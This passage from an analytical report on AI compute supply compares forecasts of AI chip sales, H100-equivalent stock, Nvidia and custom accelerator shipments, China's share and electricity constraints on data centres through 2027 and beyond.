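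Even in the new version, silicon area grows 80% in 2028 while spending grows 21%. In 2029, SemiAnalysis expects silicon area to grow 57% and spending 5%. Spending per unit of area therefore falls by a third in each year, so spending growth understates the growth in chip production. 456X Semi-AI attributes the lower prices to cheaper HBM and shrinking profit margins at Nvidia.

SemiAnalysis gave most weight to two causes. The leading labs added less new revenue in the third quarter, and lenders and investors became more cautious about data centres without a large cloud company as a customer. SemiAnalysis also blamed the US midterm elections for delaying 5.8 GW of data-centre capacity due between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

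SemiAnalysis and Nvidia can't both be right about 2027. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October, including $107.6 billion from data centres. It expects about $130 billion in the following quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). If its first quarter brought in around $80 billion, fiscal 2027 revenue will total about $420 billion, including roughly $320 billion from AI chips and their servers. Growth of 75% would raise that chip and server revenue to $560 billion. SemiAnalysis's $627 billion would then leave less than $70 billion for all other designers, but Broadcom alone already expects more than $20 billion of AI chip revenue in a quarter.

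Nvidia can see its own orders, so its guidance is probably more reliable for early 2027. It knows less about whether customers will have finished their data centres by the end of that year. SemiAnalysis's longer forecast also warrants caution, because its figure for 2029 changed by more than $500 billion in under two weeks.

### Blackwell and Rubin

Rubin has arrived more slowly than analysts expected. In April, TrendForce's *Rubin Faces Delays; Blackwell to Drive 70%+ of NVIDIA High-End GPU Shipments* (2026) cut Rubin's expected share of Nvidia's high-end shipments for the year from 29% to 22%. It raised Blackwell's share from 61% to 71% and lowered the older Hopper chips' share from 10% to 7%. Nvidia needed time to validate HBM4, switch to a new network chip and deal with higher power use and more demanding liquid cooling.

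Even 22% now looks too high, and a share of around 10% is more realistic. Nvidia booked no Rubin revenue before August and $20 billion in the following quarter, according to Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. If each GPU brought in about $55,000, which assumes a price somewhat above the B300's, that was about 360,000 GPUs. DIGITIMES's figures imply that Nvidia will ship 7.7 million chips in 2026, and 22% of that is 1.7 million. To reach that number, Nvidia would have to sell another 1.3 million Rubins in November and December, for more than $70 billion of the roughly $87 billion in total revenue that its guidance implies for those two months.

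### GPUs and custom accelerators

In October 2025, TrendForce's *Strong Demand from CSPs and Sovereign Cloud to Drive Over 20% Growth* (2025) said that in 2026 "ASIC shipments are expected to surpass those of GPUs". This most likely meant that shipments of custom accelerators would grow faster than GPU shipments, not that they would be larger. The same sentence says that Nvidia's market share would decline gradually, and TrendForce put that share at about 70% in 2025. For custom accelerators to outsell GPUs in 2026, Nvidia's share would have had to fall below 50% in one year.

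DIGITIMES's forecast that custom accelerators will overtake GPUs for the first time in 2027 supports that reading. Dividing its 2027 figures by their growth rates gives the totals for 2026.

| | 2026 | 2027 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs | 7.7m | 9.1m | 18% |
| Other GPUs | 0.8m | 1.6m | 89% |
| Google TPUs | 3.4m | 8.0m | 134% |
| Other custom accelerators | 3.8m | 7.3m | 90% |
| Total | 15.8m | 26.0m | 64.5% |

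DIGITIMES forecasts that custom accelerators will make up 46% of high-end chips in 2026 and 59% in 2027. Whether 2027 would be the first time they outnumber GPUs depends on which chips DIGITIMES counts as high-end. Epoch AI estimates that in early 2024 Google was receiving about 500,000 TPUs a quarter, while Nvidia and AMD supplied about 760,000 GPUs. If Huawei's chips and the highest estimate for Amazon's older chips are added to the TPUs, custom accelerators already outnumbered GPUs then. Most of them were weak chips, such as a TPU with a fifth of an H100's speed.

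The 2026 figure for Google may be too high. Broadcom shipped about 1.3 million TPUs in the second and third quarters combined, so the other 2.1 million would have to come from its shipments in the rest of the year and from MediaTek, Google's other supplier.

DIGITIMES's *2027年全球AI伺服器出貨將達465萬台 Google TPU伺服器佔比將破4成 超越NVIDIA* (2026) forecasts 4.65 million AI servers in 2027, with Google's TPU servers above 40% of the total and ahead of Nvidia's. Google would still ship fewer chips than Nvidia. Its 8.0 million TPUs would go into at least 1.86 million servers, or about four chips in each. Server totals vary with the definition of an AI server. MIC, a Taiwanese institute, expects 5.4 million in 2027, an increase of 17.8%, according to Lee's *AI computing power propels tech sector to US$30 trillion* (2026).

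### American and Chinese chips

China has between 5% and 12% of AI computing power, depending on what is counted. *Weekly*, a newsletter that quotes the New York Times, reports that Chinese companies held 1.16 million H100e at the end of 2025, up from 244,000 at the start of 2024. That is about 6% of all the computing power sold by then. Epoch AI estimates from customs records and domestic production that about 10% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. Part of the gap may arise because customs records cover imports by any buyer, while a count by company requires knowing who owns the chips.

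The choice of unit makes a similar difference. Europe 2031 puts China's share at 11.5% in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100e, because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work. It forecasts that the share in gigawatts will reach 15% by 2031. If the efficiency gap stayed the same, that would be only 6–7% in H100e.

Many of the chips in China are American. Huawei and Cambricon had sold about 0.74 million H100e of chips by the end of 2025, less than 4% of the world total. TrendForce expects the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu to raise their capital spending by more than 80% in 2026, according to Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026). Those four account for just over a tenth of the $887 billion in capital spending that TrendForce expects from the nine largest cloud companies. Nvidia's guidance for the next quarter excludes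 data-centre sales in China, so any such sales would add to the guided figure.

### One extrapolation, worked two ways

Two published growth rates give very different totals for 2027. Both projections start from the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, including 13.3 million sold that year.

The first method multiplies the stock by 3.3 each year:

20 × 3.3 × 3.3 = 218 million H100e

The second multiplies the yearly additions by 2.5 and adds them to the stock:

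20 + (13.3 × 2.5) + (13.3 × 2.5 × 2.5) = 20 + 33.3 + 83.3 = 137 million H100e

The first answer is 60% higher after only two years. One method multiplies a stock and the other a flow, but applying each rate to both shows that this difference explains little of the gap.

| Growth rate | Applied to the stock | Applied to additions |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 218m | 209m |
| 2.5 | 125m | 137m |

Most of the difference comes from the rates, because only the rate of 3.3 includes the 2023 surge. To reach 218 million, the industry would have to sell 46 million H100e in 2026, almost 3.5 times as many as in 2025.

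Sales so far in 2026 rule that out. At the prices Epoch AI usually assumes, Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October corresponds to about 1.5 million Blackwell GPUs and 360,000 Rubins. Dean expected a Rubin to be about six times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. If the same ratio holds in 8-bit, Nvidia sold roughly 6 million H100e that quarter. Broadcom's TPUs add 2 million, for a total of about 8 million before counting AMD, Amazon and Huawei.

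A year earlier, all designers together sold about 4 million H100e in a quarter, judging by the rise in Epoch AI's cumulative total from 12 million in mid-2025 to 16 million three months later. Quarterly sales have therefore at least doubled in a year. Both totals are rounded, so the growth could be 2.5-fold but not 3.5-fold. If sales in the whole of 2026 are 2.2 to 2.5 times those of 2025, they will total 29–33 million H100e and bring the stock to 49–53 million at the end of the year.

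DIGITIMES's chip counts offer a separate check on 2027. This estimate assumes that 70% of Nvidia's chips that year are Rubins and the rest Blackwells, that a TPU or an AMD GPU averages 2.5 H100e, and that other custom accelerators average one. The 26 million chips would then provide about 76 million H100e. The same method gives 36 million for 2026. The stock at the end of 2027 would be 132 million, close to the 137 million from the sales trend. Nvidia would supply 35% of the chips but 59% of the computing power. The total is most sensitive to Rubin's speed, since counting each Rubin as seven H100e instead of six would add more than 6 million.

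About 130 million H100e is therefore a reasonable central estimate for chips sold by the end of 2027. The estimate assumes that suppliers can make 64.5% more chips with about 50% more memory, which they can do only if the average chip has less memory than in 2026.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

AI 2027's chip forecast is the easiest to check because Dean published figures for every year.

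| AI 2027 forecast | Predicted | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| H100e made in 2025 | 11m | 13m sold |
| Stock at end of 2025 | 18m | 20m sold, 12–16m running |
| Electrical power, 2025 | 15 GW | about 30 GW |
| H100e made in 2026 | 25m | 29–33m sold |
| Stock at end of 2026 | 40m | 49–53m sold |

This is a good record for a scenario that many readers found extreme, though it underestimated chip production. Sales probably passed 40 million H100e around the end of September 2026, three months earlier than forecast. Dean called the stock "available", which could also mean chips that are running, not just sold. In that case, the forecast was somewhat high for 2025 and will be nearly exact for 2026 if chips take one quarter to install.

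The forecast did well for 2025 partly by luck, because two errors offset each other. Dean estimated the stock at 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024, while Epoch AI later estimated 6.7 million. Dean then forecast that the stock would grow by a factor of 2.1 in 2025, but it tripled.

Dean's packaging forecast was accurate. TSMC's CoWoS capacity was expected to grow about 1.6-fold a year between the end of 2024 and the end of 2026, almost exactly the rate in the model. Dean's wafer forecast was less successful. Dean considered wafers "very unlikely" to hold back chip production before 2028, but SemiAnalysis was already describing a shortage of 3 nm wafers in March 2026.

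The electricity forecast was the least accurate. Dean allowed 1,000 watts per H100e for chips made in 2024 and 750 watts for those made in 2025, including the rest of the data centre. Epoch AI's figures, which cover only computing equipment and exclude cooling, are 1,453 watts for an H100 and 836 watts per H100e for a GB200. The 30 GW estimate from Europe 2031 is approximate, although Epoch AI's *AI data centers* also puts worldwide use in the tens of gigawatts.

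TrendForce's October 2025 forecasts mostly turned out too low. It expected AI server shipments to grow more than 20% in 2026, but raised that to nearly 31% by the following August. It expected HBM use to rise more than 70%, but on current figures, it seems to have roughly doubled. TrendForce's April 2026 forecast that Nvidia's high-end shipments would grow 26% also looks much too low. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 4.4 million chips in 2025, so DIGITIMES's figure of 7.7 million for 2026 would mean growth of 75%. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose 110% in the year to October, which is hard to reconcile with only 26% more chips.

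These forecasters underestimated volume and expected new products to ship earlier than they did. Their record is a small sample from two years of exceptional spending, so it is weak evidence about 2029. SemiAnalysis's cut was the first large downward revision among these forecasts, and nobody can test it before 2027.

### Dies, servers and orders

The growth rate of chip output depends on whether one counts packages or the dies inside them. Epoch AI estimates that combined sales of Nvidia and Google chips rose from about 6.0 million in 2024 to 7.3 million in 2025, a 1.2-fold increase. If the two dies in each Blackwell are counted separately, sales rose from 6.2 million to 10.5 million, or 1.7-fold. Sevilla and colleagues' range of 1.3- to 2-fold growth is about right for dies but too high for packages.

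Huang announced 6 million Blackwell dies, and counting them as chips would have added 7.5 million H100e to the world total. Loose wording makes such mistakes easy. For example, Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) says it counts "by GPU dies" and so counts a rack of 72 GPUs as 72, but a Blackwell rack of that size has 144 logic dies.

Server counts have a similar problem, because a server can hold four chips or eight, and the chips can be old or new. TrendForce's figure of 31% growth in AI servers is compatible with computing power more than doubling in the same year.

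Orders and commitments are even less reliable as a guide to deliveries. Shilov puts Nvidia's total commitments, to customers as well as suppliers, at $540 billion. The $390 billion for supply alone would pay for 61 million B200s at their production cost, nearly seven times the number of chips DIGITIMES expects Nvidia to ship in 2027. However, that sum covers several years and much more expensive memory. Orders also did not reflect Rubin's delay, since customers kept them while Nvidia delivered later than planned.

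### Electricity and unfinished data centres

The power available at data centres limits how many of the delivered chips can run:

chips in use = the smaller of (chips delivered and installed) and (available power ÷ power per chip)

The next table applies different installation delays to the path to 137 million H100e, with additions growing 2.5-fold a year.

| Delay between sale and use | Running at end of 2026 | Running at end of 2027 |
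|---|---|---|
| None | 53m H100e | 137m H100e |
| One quarter | 42m | 108m |
| Two quarters | 33m | 86m |
| Three quarters | 26m | 68m |

If a shortage of power lengthened the average delay from one quarter to two, the world would have 22 million fewer H100e running at the end of 2027, which is more than all the AI computing power sold up to the end of 2025.

There are signs that this is starting to happen. DIGITIMES says a lack of electricity has left many North American AI data centre projects unfinished. The 5.8 GW that SemiAnalysis expects to be late could power about 2 million Rubins, at Patel's estimate of their power use. DIGITIMES's 2027 forecast for Nvidia implies about 24 GW of new power demand from Nvidia's chips alone, if 70% of them are Rubins.

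Operators can generate their own power instead of relying on the grid, but generating equipment is scarce too. Roland Berger says manufacturers of large gas turbines have five-year waiting lists. Some operators now plan data centres with as many as 100 large piston engines instead, but the big crankshafts these engines need are also in limited supply.

Newer chips do more computing per watt, so the amount of computing can grow even if the electricity supply doesn't. The table uses Epoch AI's power figures for the H100 and GB200 and Patel's for Rubin, all of which exclude power for cooling.

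| One gigawatt filled with | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 690,000 | 0.7m |
| GB200 | 480,000 | 1.2m |
| Rubin | 350,000 | 2.1m |

A company that can't get more electricity can replace its H100s with Rubins and triple its computing power at the same site. An electricity shortage therefore reduces the number of chips in use more than total computing power, and it encourages buyers to wait for the newest generation. It also makes old chips less valuable, since they use electricity that could run better ones.

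Forecasts of future power needs depend just as much on chip design. In November, SemiAnalysis cut its estimate of power demand in 2030 by about a third, with 60% of the reduction coming from an assumption that future chips would use less electricity than it had expected. The remaining 40% lowered the power estimate by about 13%, in line with the cuts to its silicon and memory estimates.

Electricity and chips can each become the limit at different times. If chips pile up in warehouses for lack of power, buyers eventually order fewer, which looks like weak demand to a chipmaker. SemiAnalysis's 30% cut to memory demand in 2028 is partly an example, because late data centres reduce the number of chips that customers can install that year. Factories would then have spare capacity even though users still wanted more computing power.
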